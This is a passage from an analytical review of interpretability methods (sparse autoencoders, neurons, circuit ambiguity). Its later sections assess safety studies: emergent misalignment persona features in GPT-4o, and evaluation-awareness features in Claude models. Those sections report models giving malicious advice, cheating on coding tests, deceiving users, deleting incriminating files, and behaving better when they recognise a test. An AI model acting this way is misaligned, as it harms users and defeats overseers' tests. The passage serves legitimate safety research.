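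| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored the 0.69 for probing but only 0.55 for editing. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change no attribute and disturb none, so 0.55 is close to the score for no edit. The same baseline applies to the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a near-tie there shows only that none of the methods edited well.

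The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest rival overall, but its directions are not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that value. By comparison, the best of 73,728 purely random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given target. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of getting within the 0.8 limit of a given feature, but a direction may not need to be that close to be useful. However, when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31 with a target at right angles to the starting value, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

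"Match" is too strong, because the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across several models, layers and types of autoencoder.

The result for labels holds up better. A soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained one. This makes sense because a label score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen dictionary's encoder was fully trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A good label score therefore gives evidence about a feature's encoder but almost no evidence about its direction, which ablation and steering use.

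In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, TopK did far better than the other autoencoders. In an easier version, where all 3,200 directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active features across a batch instead of for each input, recovered three, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

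On real activations, however, frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as the trained one. This does not show that the trained version missed the right features, because Korznikov and colleagues themselves argue that these measures cannot be used to determine whether a dictionary has found them. The result therefore does not support their conclusion that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple artificial data.

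Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that autoencoders find features even in untrained networks. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active on "teachers" and can be labelled accurately. If a feature labelled "plural noun" has an equally good counterpart in an untrained copy of the model, the label may describe only the words in the text. The comparison can't test a claim about mechanism, though, because an untrained model has no learned behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, to explain.

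### Dictionaries of other sizes and from other training runs

Even a well-trained dictionary is only one of many that a researcher could have trained on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that an autoencoder does not produce the one correct list of a model's features.

Whether a few features explain a behaviour can depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary of 4,000 features has one feature for plural nouns, while a dictionary of 64,000 has twelve, with separate features for people, animals, tools and so on. On "The teachers", one plural feature is active in either case. Over 200 varied openings, the explanation includes one plural feature with the first dictionary and twelve with the second. Both counts are correct, but each partly reflects the size of the dictionary. Running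 the analysis at two or three sizes shows whether the count is stable.

Random starting values matter too. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether a feature found in one training run has a working counterpart in another. Earlier studies had paired up features from two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions. Li kept that pairing but judged each pair by its effects. If δ is the change in the network's output when the experimenter ablates the first feature, and δ′ is the change when the experimenter ablates its match, the error is

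‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²,

with the numerator and denominator each summed over many images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match with an effect in the same direction but half the size has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

The networks were the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders in each setting, sampled 128 features from each, and compared each feature with its match in the other four autoencoders, which gives 2,560 pairs.

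| Network and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

Li had developed the test on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. With half as many features, 70% passed, so the effect of dictionary size depends on the training run.

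Two features can point the same way and still fail. The error at the layer where the ablation takes place is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and equally strong (c = r = 1) but the features are active on somewhat different parts of the images, with ρ = 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. This cheaper calculation, which doesn't require running the later layers, wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Matching by direction and encoder weights was wrong for 57 to 86.

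Feature splitting, in which one dictionary divides what another keeps together, explains few of the failures. Li tested this by letting up to eight features of the second dictionary stand in for a feature of the first. In the setting with the most passes, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,795. A weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary raised it to 1,852.

In 3,200 attempts per setting, no feature passed when its match came from an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder. Trained dictionaries clearly beat random ones here, unlike in some of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because a fixed random direction will seldom be close to a learned one. Recurrence across training runs also doesn't show that the network uses a feature. All five autoencoders had the same data and penalty, so they would tend to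 make the same mistakes. If the penalty favours a feature for "short" that absorbs "starts with S", it will probably do so in every run.

The percentages may not carry over to language models. Li's autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and those at DINOv2's layer 6 had 552 active features per token, which is not very sparse. But the check is easy to copy. To test whether a finding is specific to one dictionary, a researcher with two plural features can train a second autoencoder, repeat the search from the beginning, and see whether it finds features with the same labels and the same effects on m.

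### Features built from labelled examples

A random baseline shows what score a test gives for nothing. A supervised baseline shows how well features could do if the researcher knew in advance what to look for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for the prompts about Mary, John and the apple. Each prompt has three properties that matter to GPT-2 small: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. For every value of a property, they took the average activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. Applied to agreement, the recipe gives

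u(plural) = average after plural nouns − average after all nouns.

If one coordinate averages 3 after plural nouns and −1 after singular ones, and both are equally common, the overall average is 1. The plural feature is +2 in that coordinate and the singular feature is −2. Subtracting the plural feature and adding the singular one changes the coordinate by −4, which takes it from the plural average to the singular average.

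Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoder features on the same kind of edit under the same restriction, removing one feature and adding one. They counted an edit as correct if the model then predicted the same next token as it did after a patch from a prompt that actually differed in that property. A dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and order would pass this test by replacing everything at once, so they also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

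The standard autoencoder, with an L1 penalty, was much worse at these edits than the supervised features. Two newer types, gated and TopK, came close to them. This was a success for autoencoders, but the conditions were favourable. Both had trained only on prompts of this one kind, and the TopK version kept three features active for each activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Most public dictionaries are trained on general text, and standard autoencoders trained on general web text did worse. Their reconstructions did not preserve enough information for the task.

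Makelov and colleagues also ran the experiment with a decoder frozen at its random starting values, and it did significantly worse. This agrees with the table above, where the frozen decoder was poor at editing. Both studies suggest that learned directions matter for making targeted changes to a model's output, even though they hardly matter for label scores.

How well a supervised alternative works depends on the properties the researcher picks. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on how GPT-2 completes these prompts, and other choices they tried did no better. For agreement, grammatical number is the obvious candidate, and a few hundred labelled openings are enough to compute the difference between the singular and plural averages. The resulting direction may also encode the letter "s", so it needs testing on irregular nouns, as an autoencoder feature does. If this one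 direction preserves as much of the behaviour as ten autoencoder features, the autoencoder has not produced a smaller explanation.

### Neurons

Autoencoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret and circuits of neurons seemed large. Marks and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than circuits made of features. Arora and colleagues traced this difference in size to two choices in the method.

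The size of a neuron circuit depends on which numbers count as neurons. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that output as neurons. If one neuron adds (1, 2, −1) to three coordinates, a circuit made of output coordinates needs three nodes to represent its effect, and in a real model the output has thousands of coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

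The other choice was how to rank the units. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which fixes parts of the computation, including the attention pattern and the rescaling factor in normalisation, at their values in the current run. What remains is linear, so one backward pass scores every unit, whereas their version of integrated gradients used ten. They report that RelP also did better than other ranking methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for circuit-finding methods.

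RelP was used only to select the neurons, and the final scores were computed on the original model. Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about as few as with autoencoder features for the MLP outputs. The better ranking improved the results for neurons more than for features, and it did not improve them for features of the residual stream. A difference between ranking methods can therefore look like a difference between neurons and features, so each kind of explanation should be tested with the best ranking method available for it.

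Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so the comparison does not show that they can replace features for attention outputs or the residual stream. The Llama autoencoders may also have been a weak baseline, because they came from LlamaScope, a family for which Cho and colleagues found that nearly every word kept its rank after an ablation. However, Arora and colleagues report similar results for two Gemma 2 models with a different family of autoencoders. Most importantly, 200 neurons are a small set, but they are not an explanation until somebody labels them and tests the labels.

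#### Whether neurons are readable

Several studies from the autumn of 2026 argue that neurons can be labelled after all. Cammarata's essay, presented as a working hypothesis, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". Somebody who sees only the texts that activate it could easily count two unrelated jobs. Autoencoder features can also extend to related text in this way, so a comparison is fair only if the same person or judge applies the same rule to neurons and features.

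Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge that read a description could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, but random texts are easy to reject. In a more demanding simulation test, they ablated a neuron and then replaced its activations with values predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage, so the description must have captured much of what the rest of the model gets from the neuron.

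A label that describes only what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" after a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and after a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but it promotes the same word in both cases. Its automated description, based on what activates it, did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

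#### Readable does not mean few

The same study shows that an explanation can be interpretable without being small. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it.

Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, that 7.8% is 320 of 4,096 neurons. However, a new set of 320 was chosen in every layer for every token, and an additional expert that is always active stayed intact.

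inneratom-ai then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold. By share, larger models are sparser, and by count they are less so. "A few" is a claim about the count. Still, these figures are for predicting any token in ordinary text, which may draw on many abilities at once, and a single behaviour such as agreement can need far fewer.

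#### What is left of the argument for learned features

For MLP layers, researchers can no longer assume that an autoencoder gives smaller circuits than neurons. The difference in circuit size was best documented for subject–verb agreement, and it largely disappeared there once researchers tested the neurons fairly. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, and they don't depend on a dictionary's size or random seed, so two research groups studying the same model can discuss the same neuron.

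In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The case for learned features is stronger in attention outputs and in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special role. It may also be stronger for particular behaviours, but researchers have to show this for each one. They need to plot the faithfulness of neurons and features against the number used, on the same texts and with the same ranking method, and state whether the feature circuit includes error terms. They also need to test the labels of both neurons and features, since 50 features with poor labels are no easier to understand than 200 neurons with good ones.

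### Many circuits that pass the same test

The rival explanations so far have used other units (random directions, other dictionaries or neurons). Rivals can also use the same units but give different accounts of what the network computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to check every possibility. The networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

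There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "only x" and "only y" separately. Here is an invented network with units for both methods:

| x, y | p: x or y | q: x and y | r: only x | s: only y | ½(p − q) + ½(r + s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
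| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network answers "1" whenever the last column is above 0.25, removing r and s leaves a total of ½ or 0, and every answer is still right. The same is true if p and q are removed instead. A researcher who finds {p, q} first will therefore report a perfectly faithful circuit for the first method, while one who finds {r, s} first will report one for the second.

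Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. For example, a neuron with activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs can be read as "x or y" if a researcher counts 1 and above as true, or as "x and y" if only 2 counts as true. The readings of later neurons must be consistent with those of earlier ones, which rules out some combinations. This left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

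They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its steps. They tested neurons with a form of activation patching, in which a neuron passes if swapping its value between two inputs always changes the output as expected from the algorithm. They found 159 sets of neurons with perfect scores for just two algorithms, including at least one set for each. So the ambiguity also arises in tests that intervene on neurons, as well as in those that only compare outputs.

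The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

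These counts overstate the problem in some respects. The first approach runs each circuit alone and tests only whether its answers are right, not whether the network stops working without that circuit. In the invented example, ablating either {p, q} or {r, s} leaves every answer intact, so each circuit fails a test of completeness. Only the two together pass, and together they correctly describe the network, which uses both methods. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. When a network contains two copies of a mechanism, both explanations may be true but incomplete.

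Completeness won't remove all the ambiguity, because it doesn't determine how to interpret the neurons a researcher has chosen. A preference for simplicity won't remove it either. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their networks, choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate. Nobody knows whether language models have the same problem, because nobody can list all their circuits. Language models use the same weights for a great many tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much larger, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away with scale needs to show that it does.

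#### Does an explanation need to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to let us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to the situation in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

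The comparison with physics works only for rival explanations that predict the same result for every possible test, and most rival explanations in interpretability don't. For example, the circuits {p, q} and {r, s} give the same outputs on all four inputs but imply different results from ablating p. A further experiment can settle such cases, so accepting both explanations as equally useful would mean stopping too early.

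How much it matters that other features work equally well depends on the claim. "These two features preserve 75% of the behaviour" can be true even if ten other pairs do the same. If another pair does equally well, however, the claim "The model chooses the verb with these two features" is doubtful unless the researcher shows that the model uses both pairs or that the other pair works only under ablation. Uniqueness also matters for removing a behaviour, because ablating one sufficient set leaves the others in place.

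## Claims about safety-relevant behaviour in large models

AI companies now cite internal features as evidence about harmful behaviour in their models. These claims are harder to test than claims about subject–verb agreement because there is no single correct token to check, so a second language model usually has to grade the answers for harm. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments if the company keeps the model's activations private. The same questions still apply: what the claim is, whether the labels fit, how large the effect is, whether the features are sufficient and necessary, how baselines score, and how wide a range of inputs the test covers.

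### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning (further training) on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result with wrong advice in eight other subjects. For example, they trained one version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

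Wang and colleagues claim that a few features for "misaligned personas" control whether a model fine-tuned on bad advice behaves badly more broadly. As a plausible explanation, they propose that the model learns to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant, while learning to predict a huge range of text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, and those characters behave badly in other ways too.

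A grading model rates answers to 44 questions for malice, and the metric is the share that score 4 or 5 out of 5. Refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers are discarded and replaced with new samples.

#### How they chose ten features

The dictionary has 2.1 million features and covers the middle layer of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They ran the 44 questions through the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
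2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000, adding a vector about 40% as long as a typical activation vector at every token. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The ten features with the strongest effects became the final set.
4. They interpreted the ten features.

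Measuring features' effects before reading their labels is good practice, because the labels can't influence which features are selected. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), instead ranks features by their change in activation and then prioritises those whose labels mention jailbreaks, harmful content or sarcasm. Features chosen this way will have sinister labels whether or not they cause the behaviour. The follow-up does improve on the original by also considering the features whose activation fell most. If fine-tuning had weakened a feature for refusing harmful requests, the original ranking would have missed it.

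A weakness of the original procedure is that it used the same 44 questions to rank the features, select them, tune the steering strength and measure the effect. The ten features were selected from 1,000 for their results on these questions, so some of them probably did better here than they would on new ones. Wang and colleagues also steered the model on a broader set of 179 questions, which partly overlaps the 44, to see which kinds of misbehaviour each feature produces.

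#### Whether the labels fit

The strongest feature, number 10 in the ranking, has the label "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreak prompts and offensive passages in chat logs. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

Wang and colleagues also tested the label on prompts beyond those that activated the feature most strongly. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and had a language model pick out the "persona jailbreaks", which tell a model to play a character without scruples. A random persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The second comparison is more informative because both groups are jailbreaks.

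The grader's scores still don't distinguish a "persona" feature from a "toxic" one. The grader looked for transgressive characters, so a feature that responds to any vividly offensive text might score nearly as well.

Some of the other nine features have labels that fit the persona explanation better than others. Three describe sarcastic characters, and several more are loosely related to sarcasm. But one is labelled "first person narrative" and another "misc. fiction/narration". These two labels give no reason to expect that the features make a model malicious, so either the labels are incomplete or the persona explanation doesn't cover these features.

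#### What steering established

In the steering experiments, adding any of the ten directions made the original GPT-4o more misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is good evidence for the claim of "control" in the paper's title.

Steering experiments are weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes behaviour through these features, because the edits may be much larger than the changes that fine-tuning makes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the toxic-persona feature from 0.1 to 0.6, and the steering experiment adds 6. The experiment then tests a rise twelve times as large as the one fine-tuning caused. Subtracting 6 in the fine-tuned model takes the feature to −5.4, a value that an autoencoder feature never has. Such an edit might suppress malicious answers even in a model that had become malicious in some other way.

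A separate experiment suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen the feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic-persona direction and measured how well the steered model predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Strengthening this direction can therefore lower the loss during fine-tuning on wrong advice.

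The evidence also suggests that one feature is not enough to explain the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature made it produce false statements. The fine-tuned models had their own mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the mixture produced by steering with any single feature.

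The toxic-persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. In other models, its activation and the misalignment score came apart:

- When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code.
- A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also had a more active feature and a score of zero. It did, however, deceive users more often in other tests.
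- Some models trained on answers written by people scored as misaligned while the feature stayed fairly quiet. Many of their answers were close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think that a different process was at work.

They describe the first two cases as a possible early warning. The deception results support this interpretation for the model that cheats, but the same cases show that a moderate rise in the feature doesn't by itself produce the behaviour the metric measures.

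| Question | Status | Experiment that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Control shown; the share of misalignment that the features explain is unknown | Set in advance the share that the ten features must account for |
| Label | Well supported for "toxic persona", weaker for the rest | Test harmless characters, and toxic text with no character |
| Effect | Shown in both directions | Repeat on questions that played no part in the selection |
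| Sufficiency | Shown only for strong steering | Raise the ten features in GPT-4o by exactly as much as fine-tuning does |
| Necessity | Not shown | Return the ten features to their original values in the fine-tuned models |
| Baselines | No steering results for random features | Put 1,000 random features through the same selection |
| Range of inputs | Nine sets of training data, one main model | Use naturally occurring bad data and other model families |

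The baselines should also include a simpler direction, the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo and colleagues computed this direction in other models. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues cite this result as support and report that autoencoders helped them progress faster than simpler methods, but they give no measured comparison of the two.

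They also point out that this was an easy case. The behaviour was already known, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the cause of the behaviour was likely to be among the largest internal changes. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic-persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Two of the ten ranked outside the top 1,000.

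### Features for being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a company's report on the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. It claims only that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

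Anthropic compared the model's features early and late in post-training. Of the ten features whose activation rose most on tests of misaligned behaviour, several related to fake or fictional content. The researchers chose four features for further study: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They added six features they had found less systematically, including "living in a simulation or dream", and four vectors computed from pairs of contrasting prompts.

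They then steered against each of these 14 directions to suppress it, and counted misaligned actions. The main test used honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Unmodified model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
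| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. Only some of these suppressions increased the rate of misaligned actions, mostly to between 1% and 5%.

#### What the random features rule out

Anthropic ran the same test with ten random features from the dictionary, using vectors of the same length as for the ten chosen features. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This control, which the persona study lacks, counts against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

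The control is weaker evidence about the four contrast vectors, because the researchers matched the random vectors to the autoencoder features but did not give the contrast vectors a standard length. Random features are also an easy baseline. A harder one would use features that are active on the same prompts but have other labels, such as "AI refusal and cautious response language", which had the second-largest increase on the honeypots. If suppressing that feature produced just as many misaligned actions, the effect would not be specific to recognising a test.

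#### Whether the features represent being tested

Anthropic labelled the features based on the texts that activate them most and the output tokens they promote. For the four main features, people replaced the automatic labels with ones written by hand. None of these labels is "this is a test", so the link to evaluation awareness is inferred from what the features have in common.

The most important feature, "fake or suspicious content", could be active because the story contains wrongdoing, rather than because the story seems artificial. Suppressing it could then make the model less likely to notice the wrongdoing. The feature promotes tokens such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the honeypots contain a lot of fraud. One transcript counts against this explanation, because the model still noticed the problem with the feature suppressed. It used personal data marked "do not use" and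 wrote that it was violating the policy. Measuring the feature on many genuine reports of fraud and many obviously artificial but harmless tests would separate the two explanations.

Anthropic can't rule out the possibility, raised in the earlier objection, that the directions also encode ethical behaviour. It considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. For example, the prompts in one pair differ only in whether they introduce "a fictional scenario" or "a real scenario".

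#### How much awareness explains

Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on this by about 11 percentage points. Suppressing the most effective direction reversed 8 or 9 points of that improvement. On the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases, and suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate by only a few points, even though the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested. Awareness of being tested may therefore explain most of the improvement on the honeypots but little of it on the research-sabotage test. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for part of the improvement and that the size of its effect depends strongly on the test.

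Even the larger figure depends on the edit removing only awareness. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without obvious damage, and left out garbled transcripts. In the example they discuss at length, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. They suggest that the edit may have pushed the model to take every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

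Anthropic also argues that the "fake or suspicious content" feature affects the unedited model's behaviour. The feature became more active on the honeypots during training, and suppressing it leads to more misaligned behaviour, so its rise probably explains part of the improvement. Both findings fit that explanation, but suppressing the feature may change its activity by a different amount than training did.

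| Question | Status | Experiment that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A partial effect shown on some tests | State the expected share for each test in advance |
| Label | Plausible, based on top examples and promoted tokens | Compare real fraud with harmless artificial tests |
| Effect | Clear for the best directions, small or absent for others | Report results for a range of fixed strengths |
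| Sufficiency | Not shown by suppression | Raise the features in Sonnet 4 and see whether it behaves better |
| Necessity | Partly shown, with strong edits | Give the final model the features' values from early in training |
| Baselines | Ten random features, no misaligned actions on honeypots | Add active features with unrelated labels, and match the contrast vectors |
| Range of inputs | Several kinds of test, with different results | Use realistic tasks unlike those in training |

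The last row matters because the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used to train the model. In another experiment, an AI auditor held longer conversations with the model from 50 starting prompts. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" again increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of suppressing random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions, and the researchers saw no sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own. They also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but they describe these experiments as "far from airtight" and don't treat the absence as proof.

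### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the weight of internal evidence

By late 2026 Anthropic was applying internal evidence to whole conversations as well as to selected features. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what the products' system card reports about the model recognising tests.

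An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the internal readouts contain no sign that the model treats the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that treating the situation as a test is unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or above mean that the readouts connect treating the situation as a test to a particular choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

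A score of 6 makes a causal claim, because the awareness has to "shape a substantive choice". A readout can show that the model represents the situation as a test just before it refuses a request, but showing that this representation shaped the refusal requires removing it and checking whether the model still refuses. cheema makes a related complaint that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour when the model recognises a test. The 43% has very different implications depending on whether the awareness made the model slightly more polite in those transcripts or stopped it from deleting files.

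The judge also needs a baseline, which a researcher could get by pairing each transcript with the internal readouts from a different transcript, much like shuffling labels. If the judge still gave many scores of 6 or more, it would be relying on the visible text. Running the pipeline on transcripts of ordinary use would show how often it reports awareness of a test when there is no test.

| Question | Status for Mythos 5.2 | Experiment that would fill the gap |
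|---|---|---|
| Claim | Awareness shapes a choice in 43% of audits | Define the change in behaviour that counts as shaping |
| Label | A judge's reading of internal evidence | Score real use and disguised tests without telling the judge which is which |
| Effect | Little or no estimate, according to cheema | Measure behaviour with the representation suppressed |
| Sufficiency | Not established by the scores | Add the representation in realistic tasks |
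| Necessity | Not established by the scores | Remove it in the transcripts that scored 6 or more |
| Baselines | Earlier models | Use mismatched readouts and random edits of equal size |
| Range of inputs | Automated audits | Include long tasks from actual use |

Checking an explanation with other methods is more important when the explanation is free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful description directly, so they checked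 their case studies with other methods.

In its 2026 safety reports, Anthropic mostly uses evidence from model internals as a reason for caution about behavioural tests. The June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the models' behaviour in incidents during cybersecurity tests.

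Uncertain evidence that a model recognises tests can justify building more realistic ones, since a mistake would only waste some work. Evidence of the same quality would not justify relaxing a safeguard on the grounds that no worrying feature had appeared.

The system cards also make some stronger claims. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that its occasional reckless actions are transgressive. An active feature labelled "transgressive action" would be evidence for this, but it could also be responding to the wording of a risky command. To support the word "aware", the feature should activate differently for authorised and unauthorised deletions that use the same command.

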